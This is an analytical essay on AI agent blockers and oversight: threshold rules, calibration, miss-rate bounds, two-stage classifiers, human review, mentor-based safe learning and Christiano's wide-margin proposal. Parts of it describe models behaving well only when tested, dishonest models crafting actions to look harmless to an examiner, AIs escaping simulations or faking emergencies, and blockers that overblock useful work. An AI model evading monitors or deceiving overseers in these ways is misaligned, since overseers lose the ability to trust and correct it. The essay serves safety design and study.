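*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If c is 1 and L is 1,000,000, the threshold is about one in a million, so the blocker should stop even an action that is 99.999% certain to be harmless.

The threshold should differ between actions because some are worth more than others. Blocking a dead-end street loses almost no value, so even a tiny risk justifies it. If blocking the only road to a hospital loses 100 units of value, the threshold for that road is about one in 10,000.

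Designers who let an agent work at all accept some finite L, even if they never write it down. If L were infinite, as "must not happen even once" might suggest, the threshold would be zero and the blocker would stop every action that nobody could prove safe. Accepting a finite L also means accepting some catastrophes if the agent acts often enough. An agent that takes 100 million actions, each with a risk just under one in a million, will cause about 100 catastrophes.

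### Why the rule is hard to apply

The rule needs a calibrated classifier, one whose scores match real frequencies. Of the actions it scores at 0.000001, one in a million should be catastrophic. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that some classifiers' scores only rank cases from less to more likely. Checking calibration at one in a million would take millions of labelled actions with roughly that score.

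Designers can rescale the scores to match observed frequencies, but *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) warns that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. A classifier that gave every action the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a blocker. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a classifier can also be accurate around one threshold but very unreliable elsewhere on its scale. Designers who change their minds about L may therefore need to do more than move the threshold.

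Training data also distort the scores, because designers usually include far more catastrophes than an agent would attempt. Suppose half of the training examples are catastrophic, but only one action in ten million is catastrophic in use. An action with a one-in-a-million risk is then ten times as likely as average to be catastrophic. In the training data, that corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or a score of 10/11. The right threshold under the corrections in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) is therefore about 0.91, not 0.000001.

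That calculation assumes the classifier is right about which actions are suspicious. The very low thresholds in the Atari and injury-filter studies protected against the classifier's mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

People also disagree about L. Insurers can put a price on a missed cancer, and *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) uses such prices to set thresholds for classifiers that flag possible cancers. On average, a miss costs about 10 times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. In the worst scenarios it costs 82 times as much, which gives a threshold of 1.2%. Nobody has comparable prices for most catastrophes. If one person puts L at a million and another at a billion, their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

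### A ceiling on misses

Neyman–Pearson classification lets designers choose a classifier without deciding how many false positives are worth accepting to prevent one missed catastrophe. They set a ceiling α on the miss rate, then look for the classifier with the fewest false positives that stays below it. The injury filter was built the other way around, by limiting the loss of quality and then making misses as rare as possible.

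A threshold that meets the ceiling on a set of examples can still have a true error rate above it, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 data sets and each time chose a threshold with a measured error rate of at most 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the cases, because a measured rate can easily be too low by chance.

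Their remedy is to set aside some examples that the classifier never trains on. In the simplest version, a blocker's designers set aside n catastrophic actions and put the threshold just below the lowest score among them. The true miss rate exceeds α only if none of the n examples comes from the lowest-scoring share α of catastrophic actions, and the chance of that is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, they need

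n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, a 5% ceiling requires 59 examples and a 0.1% ceiling requires 2,995. Extra examples allow a higher threshold, which would reduce false positives. With 93 examples, the designers could set the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the lowest and still keep the 5% ceiling.

The cost rule assumes that designers know c and L and have calibrated probabilities. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that the rule doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the rate of the more serious error. The Neyman–Pearson method doesn't require c or L, and it works with scores that only rank actions. However, it assumes that future catastrophic actions resemble the examples, and someone still has to choose α. If an agent attempts ten catastrophic actions over its lifetime and the miss rate is 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%.

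A ceiling on misses also does not limit false alarms. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 records, of which only 60 preceded one. To keep false alarms to 40% of the harmless cases, forecasters would have to set the ceiling on misses at about 20%.

### Needless blocks for each catastrophe

Suppose one action in ten million is catastrophic, and a blocker stops all of these along with 0.1% of harmless actions. Out of ten million actions, it will block about 10,000 needlessly and one justifiably. If a catastrophe does a million times as much harm as a needless block, the blocker prevents 100 times as much harm as it causes, even though 99.99% of its blocks are needless.

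Widening the blocked class requires a separate calculation. If a lower threshold raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, it would add 90,000 needless blocks for every catastrophe the agent attempts. Given the relative harms assumed here, that is worthwhile only if the blocker catches at least another 9% of catastrophes. A blocker that already catches 95% can't improve that much, because only 5% remain.

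### What clean tests can show

Only tests with catastrophic actions reveal a blocker's miss rate. In the example above, ten million actions in ordinary use would include only about one catastrophic attempt. If no accident occurred, that would show that accidents are rare, but it would provide almost no evidence of how well the blocker works.

The 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, given earlier for the risk of an action after n safe trials, also applies to the miss rate of a blocker that catches all of n independent catastrophic test actions. A blocker with a miss rate of 3/n would pass all n tests only about 5% of the time. After 120 tests without a miss, the number of labelled catastrophes used for the Pong blocker, the miss rate could still be 2.5%. An agent that attempted a thousand catastrophes could cause 25 of them. To support a miss rate of one in a million, testers would need about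 three million catastrophic actions.

These bounds hold only while new catastrophes resemble the tests. Tests drawn from an agent's past behaviour, however many, lose their value once the agent finds a new way to cause harm, as the Road Runner agent did in the corner of the screen.

### A cheap check followed by a costly one

The first check in a two-stage blocker like the one in Claude Code should be much broader than a blocker working alone, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. If the second classifier clears 99% of the false alarms in the earlier example, about 100 needless blocks remain for each catastrophe instead of 10,000. If we count the harm of a second check as 0.001, the threshold for the first stage falls to one in a billion.

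The second classifier can be expensive because it runs on few actions. If f is the share of harmless actions that the first stage passes on, the average cost of checking a harmless action is

cost of first check + f × cost of second check.

Anthropic tested such pairs in 2025, before it built the probe-based filter described earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The detectors that needed the least computation were probes, and the best probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. A detector made by retraining only the guarded model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that adds about 25% to the computation.

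When the second stage was a very large classifier, the best of these detectors cut the compute needed for checking by a factor of more than ten, with no significant loss of accuracy. For example, if a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second stage and passes on 5% of harmless requests, the average compute per request falls to 5.1% of what running the second stage on every request would take. Some two-stage detectors were even slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes.

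However, the second stage never sees what the first lets through, so the pair misses at least as many dangerous requests as the first stage does, and an attacker only has to fool the weaker classifier. Cunningham and colleagues showed that the pairs use little compute, but they had not tested their detectors against people trying to fool them, so the results don't show that the pairs are robust.

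### Asking a person

The system can ask a person to decide. If a review costs r and the reviewer is always right, asking has the lowest expected cost when p is between r/L and 1 − r/c, provided that a review costs much less than a needless block. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives this rule and applies it to predicting heart failure. In its example, the system clears patients with a risk below 5%, refers those between 5% and 80% for manual review, and flags the rest without a review.

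With c = 1, L = 1,000,000 and r = 0.1, the blocker should ask about any action with a risk between one in ten million and 90% if reviewers never make mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. At that error rate, asking is the best choice only for risks between about 0.7 and 1.0 in a million. The blocker should allow actions below that range and block those above it without asking. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a similar rule for cases where both kinds of error are equally bad. An agent should ask only if its own chance of error exceeds the answerer's error rate plus the cost of asking.

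Frequent requests make reviewers less careful, as Anthropic found with its testers. If there were 10,000 false alarms for each catastrophe, a person who reviewed 200 alarms a day would see a real one about every fifty working days, and would almost always be right to approve the action. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents contact people, therefore has an agent ask only if it is unsure of its next step, if the step is irreversible, such as transferring money, or if it is stuck.

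When an agent asks for help also matters. An agent that waits learns more about whether it needs help, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the agent may take an irreversible step in the meantime.

The Neyman–Pearson method does not limit false positives, and human review can also help make up for this. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies classifiers that leave some cases undecided to keep both error rates low on the cases they do decide. A person could judge the undecided cases, but if there are many, reviewer fatigue becomes a problem again.

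### Wider permission for vetted users

Companies can use the same rule to justify giving vetted users more freedom, because vetting lowers p. Suppose one in ten million requests from the public is catastrophic, and a certain kind of chemistry question is 100 times as likely to be catastrophic as the average request. Its risk is one in 100,000, ten times the threshold, so the blocker should stop it. If checks on a user's identity and employer make misuse 100 times less likely, the same question from that user has a risk of one in ten million and should go through.

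Needless blocks also cost these users more. If c is 10 for them instead of 1, their threshold rises to one in 100,000.

Vetting helps less if attackers can steal or buy a vetted account, and people who want dangerous help have a strong reason to try. It also does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes, since an agent working for an honest engineer can still delete the customer records.

### Agents that learn when to ask

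An agent could learn from the answers it gets and ask less often over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when this is possible. Their agent faces T situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The aim is for this chance to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of situations in which the agent asks falls towards zero.

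The analysis assumes that a mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses advice for one situation in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant K times the distance between the two. The assumption fails if the agent measures distance badly, for example by comparing only the text of two commands.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of situations it asks about falls to zero. This holds even if the mentor would never cause one. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own right action that gives no hint about the others. With K = 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But an agent that faces a million situations and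 asks about only 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple family of policies. The family can have finite VC dimension, provided that situations do not cluster too tightly. Alternatively, it can have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that allows an adversary to choose the situations. The agent keeps a guess at the mentor's policy and corrects it by asking the mentor at random moments. It takes the action its guess suggests if the mentor has recommended that action in a similar situation, and otherwise it asks. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, while asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from doing too much harm.

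If n measurements describe a situation, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of questions grows at most as fast as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in a world where actions have permanent effects and the agent is never reset. Without help, the agent may have to guess which of two actions leads to high reward forever and which leads to low reward forever. With a mentor, both its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow at most as fast as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent only has to match the mentor, so it may perform no better than a mediocre mentor does.

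The table applies the bounds on questions to a million situations, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

| Measurements per situation | Share of situations with a question, 2024 bound | Share of situations with a question, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten measurements, the agent might ask the reviewer more than half the time, so these guarantees do little to reduce a tired reviewer's workload. The 2025 paper suggests giving the agent recorded data to start from. The paper's algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current detector can do.

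Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor. It can follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or do nothing and earn 0. They assume that rewards change gradually between similar situations and that the policy does well in one familiar situation. The agent experiments only within a distance of ln T from that situation, and stops using the policy in any small region where evidence shows the policy does harm. Beyond that distance, it does nothing. Its average loss per situation shrinks to zero as T grows, as long as the mix of situations stays the same.

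The loss includes up to 1 for every distant situation in which the policy would have worked. If 1% of a million situations are distant, this part of the loss could reach 10,000. Liaw and Plaut call this part "the price of caution" and prove that it is sometimes unavoidable. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can safely find out whether to act.

### Caution about anything new

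*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which considers rewards as low as −M possible. After a long run of high rewards, it can gain little from trying anything new and might lose a great deal. It asks a mentor to take over whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. The mentor only needs to know a safe action, whereas the overseer in the Atari study had to recognise every catastrophic one.

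Suppose a computer program b bits long can recognise some event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if M is at least 2^(b+k), where k is a constant, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. This gives another reason to block a broad, simple class. If the class takes ten fewer bits to describe than the catastrophes inside it, M can be about a thousand times smaller, and the bound on how often the agent needs rescuing shrinks in proportion. But the mentors then have to avoid the whole class, not only the catastrophes.

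The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, falling noticeably short on only slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps. But no computer can run the exact algorithm, and the agent avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones. The agent may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor that lacks its caution.

### Practising on likely catastrophes

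An earlier proposal by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor needs no mentor during real work. She treats the choice of a policy as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly tries one of several options and sees how well it does. *Online Learning 2*, a write-up of her idea, separates training from use. During training, catastrophic choices do no harm because they happen in a simulation or people only evaluate them. After training, the learner must pick a policy that almost never causes a catastrophe.

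A learner that practised on ordinary situations would need an enormous number of them to notice a rare failure. Taylor's learner instead draws situations from a guess about where each policy is likely to fail. The guess needs a "grain of truth", which means roughly that it makes every dangerous situation at least 1/a as likely as it is among the policy's actual failures. With a = 100, at least one practice situation in 100 would expose a failure, even if failures occur only once in ten million ordinary situations. The amount of practice needed then depends on a instead of on how small a risk the designers will tolerate.

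Plaut's agents need a mentor available, while Taylor's learner needs a good guess about failures it may never have seen, as well as either a realistic simulation or careful evaluators. According to the write-up, a single guess with a grain of truth for every policy and situation may be very hard to find. The separation between practice and use may also fail, since an AI that escaped its simulation could cause a real catastrophe while still learning to avoid one.

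## Whether a wide margin leaves room for important work

The experiments described so far involve fairly modest tasks, such as walking, driving and writing stories. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that an AI could also do very important work while keeping a wide margin around catastrophe. Christiano, who according to Filan (2021) ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before joining ARC, wanted to build AI assistants that could compete with any rival system and would only ever try to help their operators. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes the plan, and Christiano defended it in the comments.

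Preventing nuclear war is one example of important work. Zhu doesn't expect the assistants to do this by themselves. But 1,000 competent people could make substantial progress in ten years, and an AI assistant might help its operators make similar progress much faster and more cheaply.

### Christiano's argument

An AI's designers can recover from most of its mistakes by adding the case to the training data and retraining the AI. Christiano calls a failure catastrophic if people could never recover from it, even if it happened in the laboratory. For example, an AI might respond to an unfamiliar situation by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct its mistakes.

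Irrecoverable failures are a small part of what can go wrong, so Christiano thinks an AI can be extremely conservative about them. It only has to avoid one class of actions, not reproduce people's judgement exactly. A great many policies avoid that class, and training can then search for the most useful of them.

Zhu adds that this class is easy to learn. Human values are nuanced, but an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would object to being killed or manipulated, and that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

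Small mistakes might still add up to a catastrophe. Zhu replies that people make such mistakes too, and that the aim is only to build an assistant that never tries to cause a catastrophe. This still limits what a blocker can do, because if a thousand acceptable decisions together lead to disaster, there may be no single action for it to stop.

Christiano's hope depends on two premises. The first is that doing a task while keeping a wide margin is not much harder than just doing the task. The second is that training can distinguish models that keep the margin from models that would fail catastrophically in some situation.

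### Keeping the margin while doing the task

One commenter doubted that anyone could separate a large task from its dangers. An AI helping to prevent nuclear war might have to advise a government on an ambiguous radar signal, and bad advice could start the war. The AI would then have to consider how to avoid catastrophe in all its reasoning.

Designers could split the work into small decisions and let several copies of the AI vote on each. But copies of one model tend to share its flaws, so they may all make the same mistake.

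Christiano agreed that nobody can split off the risk of catastrophe, and said he had spoken carelessly. He wanted to separate the requirement that the AI perform well on average from the requirement that it never work against its overseers in any situation.

The commenter doubted that these would be enough, and wrote them as a single score for a policy π:

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here o is what the AI observes, a is the action it takes, f measures how good the action is, and c measures how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is in that situation. The first term is the average performance, and the second is a penalty for the worst situation.

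This score judges each situation separately, although the value of a decision can depend on what the AI does elsewhere. One of the commenter's examples is a group of copies that have to meet. Suppose two copies, which can't contact each other, must each go to either the station or the airport. They score 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Let s₁ and a₁ be the first copy's separate scores for the station and the airport, and s₂ and a₂ the second copy's. The scores would have to satisfy

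s₁ + s₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 1,

s₁ + a₂ = 0 and a₁ + s₂ = 0.

The first line makes the four scores add up to 2, and the second makes them add up to 0, so no such scores exist. Missing a meeting is not a catastrophe, so the catastrophe term doesn't help.

A blocker that checks one action at a time also has to forbid some actions that are usually harmless. Suppose one copy can open a gas valve and another can light a furnace, and neither knows what the other is doing. Each action is harmless alone, but together they cause an explosion. To rule this out, the blocker has to forbid one of the two actions altogether.

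Christiano answered that overseers can judge each decision by the difference it makes, given how the rest of the system currently behaves. If the second copy usually goes to the station, the first should get a higher score for going there too. This method can get stuck, for example when a prize requires three right answers and an agent that has none gains nothing by getting one right. The overseer then has to reward the first right answer in the expectation that others will follow. Christiano added that every decision-maker faces such difficulties. They count against his plan only if a rival AI without the safeguards would handle them better.

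He also gave the catastrophe requirement a more limited purpose, to stop a few decisions from mattering vastly more than the rest. Suppose one decision in a million matters ten million times as much as an ordinary one. An AI that practises on 100,000 random decisions has about a 90% chance of never seeing one of these, even though they account for most of what is at stake. If a separate guarantee rules out disaster in those cases, average performance becomes a much better guide to the rest.

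This defence makes the premise more plausible by narrowing it. The margin covers actions such as deceiving the operators or disabling their controls, but not honest mistakes about a radar signal. People already do important work within such limits. Diplomats have negotiated arms treaties without seizing power from the governments that employ them, so at least some useful policies stay well away from the actions the margin covers.

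Yudkowsky objected that training never produces exactly the behaviour designers aim for. He expected the trained behaviour to have odd exceptions in situations that look ordinary, and he expected a powerful AI searching for unusual plans to run into them. Christiano replied that he didn't need an exact match, because a wide margin leaves room for error, and that designers would keep training the AI on the unusual situations it produced. Retraining works for recoverable errors, but a single exception that leads to an irrecoverable error would defeat the plan, so designers have to find any such exception during training, before it causes the error.

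### Recognising a model that keeps the margin

An AI has to reject catastrophic options when it really has them, but nobody can safely test directly whether it will. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as the most fundamental problem in controlling what AI systems are motivated to do.

Testers can search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on what they find. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may still find inputs by accident that the testers never tried, and attackers may search harder than the testers did. A model might also behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. As an illustration, Christiano supposes that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 30th failure would then take 34 years, and a thousand times as much computing power would uncover only about ten more. The real world is far more varied than any test, so it will eventually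 produce some of the remaining failures.

His remedy is to test each new model with a much more capable team, made up of many copies of an earlier, trusted AI. The team wouldn't have to catch a flaw every time, because the designers could repeat the test. If each test has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, six independent tests would all miss it only once in a million times. But repeating the test wouldn't help with a flaw that the team can't recognise.

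In the less favourable case, where the examiner is weaker than the model, ARC would give the examiner more time and let it question the model about each part of a proposal, check the answers for inconsistencies and run its own experiments. The examiner could also flag any part it doesn't understand, which amounts to blocking a very broad class of actions.

A much cleverer model might still propose a catastrophic action that the examiner thinks it understands, and a rule against incomprehensible proposals wouldn't block it. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without having to find an example. Such an estimate could in principle expose a dishonest model if the examiner would recognise the proposal even once in a trillion times. But a model that knows the examiner has no chance of recognising the proposal can act catastrophically while appearing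 harmless.

The examiner may also flag harmless proposals, much as image classifiers misjudge certain pictures. Suppose an honest model triggers a false alarm once in a billion proposals, and a dishonest one triggers the same false alarms plus one real alarm per trillion proposals. Their alarm rates are then 1,000 and 1,001 per trillion, which would be extremely hard to tell apart. False positives therefore not only block useful work but also hide the evidence that designers need to decide which model to trust.

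ARC's proposed solution is to find out whether an action looked harmless because it was harmless or because the model carefully chose it to look that way. ARC has no finished method for doing this. Christiano himself called the difficulty of guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems like today's might be impossible. This premise has much less support than his other one.

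### Whether a safe policy always exists

Christiano's formal version of the problem also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in any environment. A commenter called this a strong assumption. It requires either limits on what the environment can do or a judge who evaluates the agent's decisions instead of their outcomes.

Judging decisions weakens the guarantee to one that the agent never knowingly causes a catastrophe, so catastrophes can still happen. The commenter suspected that this would amount to training an agent to reliably accept human correction.

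Some situations offer only risky options. Suppose an agent has three, with a 3%, 5% and 40% chance of disaster. A blocker that stops every action with a risk above 1% stops all three. If it instead stops any action more than five percentage points riskier than the safest one, it stops only the third. Defining C relative to the safest option always leaves at least one action outside it, but the blocker has to estimate the risk of every option. A simple rule such as a speed cap checks only the proposed action, so it may block an action that is safe enough.

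### A flood

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The town downstream floods if the dam releases more than 2,500 cubic metres of water per second, and a blocker caps the release at 1,000. In ordinary weather, this wide margin hardly interferes with the dam's operation.

Then a storm sends 3,000 cubic metres per second into the reservoir for ten hours. The reservoir has room for another 36 million cubic metres, and the dam will collapse if water overflows it. A steady release of 2,000 cubic metres per second would be just enough to save the dam without harming the town. At the capped rate, the reservoir fills up in five hours, after which the gates would have to let out all 3,000 and flood the town. The last chance to avoid both disasters comes after three hours and twenty minutes, when the AI has to raise the release to 2,500.

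ARC warns in a footnote that filtering a model's output can itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback action. At the dam, the fallback of keeping the release at 1,000 is safe at first but becomes fatal later.

The operators could make sure that someone can lift the cap within three hours. They could also let the cap rise with the forecast inflow, but the blocker would then depend on the forecast and have to learn a more complicated boundary. A general exception for emergencies would be risky, because a malfunctioning or dishonest AI could use it by wrongly reporting an emergency.

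Christiano could reply that the storm caused the disaster and that the AI did no worse than an unattended dam. But if the town dismissed its gate operators when it installed the AI, the AI should be compared with the people who would have opened the gates. As people hand over more work to AI systems, those systems can do more harm by refusing to act.

### An invention that resembles a weapon

Several medicines for Alzheimer's disease act on the same enzyme as nerve gas, though their effect is much milder and wears off. A simple rule that blocks an AI from designing any chemical that acts on this enzyme stops it from designing nerve gas, but also from improving those medicines.

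The loss may be small if the AI can find a different, equally good treatment for Alzheimer's, but whether one exists depends on undiscovered biology. For inventions, the designers of a blocker often can't know in advance how much harm over-blocking would do, whereas the operators of a delivery robot can at least measure the longer route.

An invention might also be too complex for anyone to judge. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that people can't follow. They can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it, as ARC's cautious examiner would, and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do.

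This might exclude less than it seems, because checking is often easier than inventing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is right. A weak examiner can therefore approve some inventions it could never have made. Checking an accelerator for disastrous side effects is harder, because the examiner has to rule out every way the accelerator could go wrong.

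Designers could also train the AI to explain itself. In the plan Zhu describes, overseers reward an assistant for answering questions about its reasons in as much detail as they want. Such an assistant might look for a design that people can understand. If the clearer design worked nearly as well, most of the loss would disappear. But Zhu lists getting clear explanations of an AI's reasoning as a major unsolved problem.

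### When caution makes people less safe

A blocker protects people only while they keep using it. Suppose 100 companies use AI agents, and each agent adds 1 unit of catastrophic risk with a strict blocker, 5 with a moderate blocker, and 100 with no blocker. If the moderate blocker annoys one company into switching to an unguarded agent, the total risk is 99 × 5 + 100 = 595. The strict blocker leads to the same total if it drives away five companies. If it drives away ten, the total is 1,090, which is more dangerous than using the moderate blocker and losing one company.

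The reports from 2026 show some pressure in this direction. One founder's customers wanted to depend less on Claude, and Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity safeguards within about three months of its launch. Claude Code's strict rule on sending data to outsiders also gives some users a reason to switch off the blocker. The reports don't show how many people moved to less guarded systems or whether any harm followed.

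Developers face a similar temptation. *Bounded AI might be viable* predicts that, if nothing changes, the leading AI companies will keep pursuing the most profitable capabilities and invest only enough in safety to stay reliably profitable in the short term. This is an opinion about their incentives, and Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 with very broad safeguards is some evidence against it. Anthropic later narrowed those safeguards, which fits the prediction better, although improved classifiers explain part of the change.

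In one of Zhu's scenarios, two countries race to build advanced AI. Both know the danger, but neither wants to limit the power of its systems. Christiano intended his assistants for situations like this, so they have to do nearly everything a reckless rival's AI can do, which is harder than being able to do important work. Yudkowsky doubted that a careful project could manage this, because he understood the plan to allow only about six extra months to get an elaborate training method working.

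The scenario ends well if the assistants help the two countries agree on a treaty. A treaty could also let both countries accept wide margins without either falling behind. In Zhu's more pessimistic version, the countries go to war and the one with the more powerful AI wins, so a margin that weakened one country's AI could decide the outcome.

### The case for accepting the loss

People can usually recover from too much blocking, because designers can narrow the blocked class later, when they have better classifiers and more experience. They may not get another chance if the class is too narrow and a catastrophic action gets through.

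The possible gain is also very large. About 60 million people die each year. If a wide margin delays, by ten years, medical advances that would prevent 5% of those deaths, 30 million more people die. If the margin also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives on average. This counts only people alive today, and anyone who also counts future generations should accept the margin for a much smaller reduction in risk.

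The result depends on how much the margin lowers the risk. If it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it saves 8 million lives on average but loses 30 million. In this example, the margin is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.375 percentage points.

A wide margin may also sacrifice less than a comparison with an unrestricted AI suggests. The unrestricted AI provides its extra benefits only if it doesn't cause a catastrophe first. People can also do some of the blocked work themselves. Zhu's team of 1,000 people working for ten years provides 10,000 years of labour. If an AI could do all of it except the 1% that involves irreversible steps, ten people could do the remaining 100 years of labour in ten years. They could review the AI's research, negotiate in person and sign the treaty. This division of labour suits work that can wait for a person, as most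 diplomacy and research can. At the dam, it works only if someone can reach the controls within three hours and twenty minutes.
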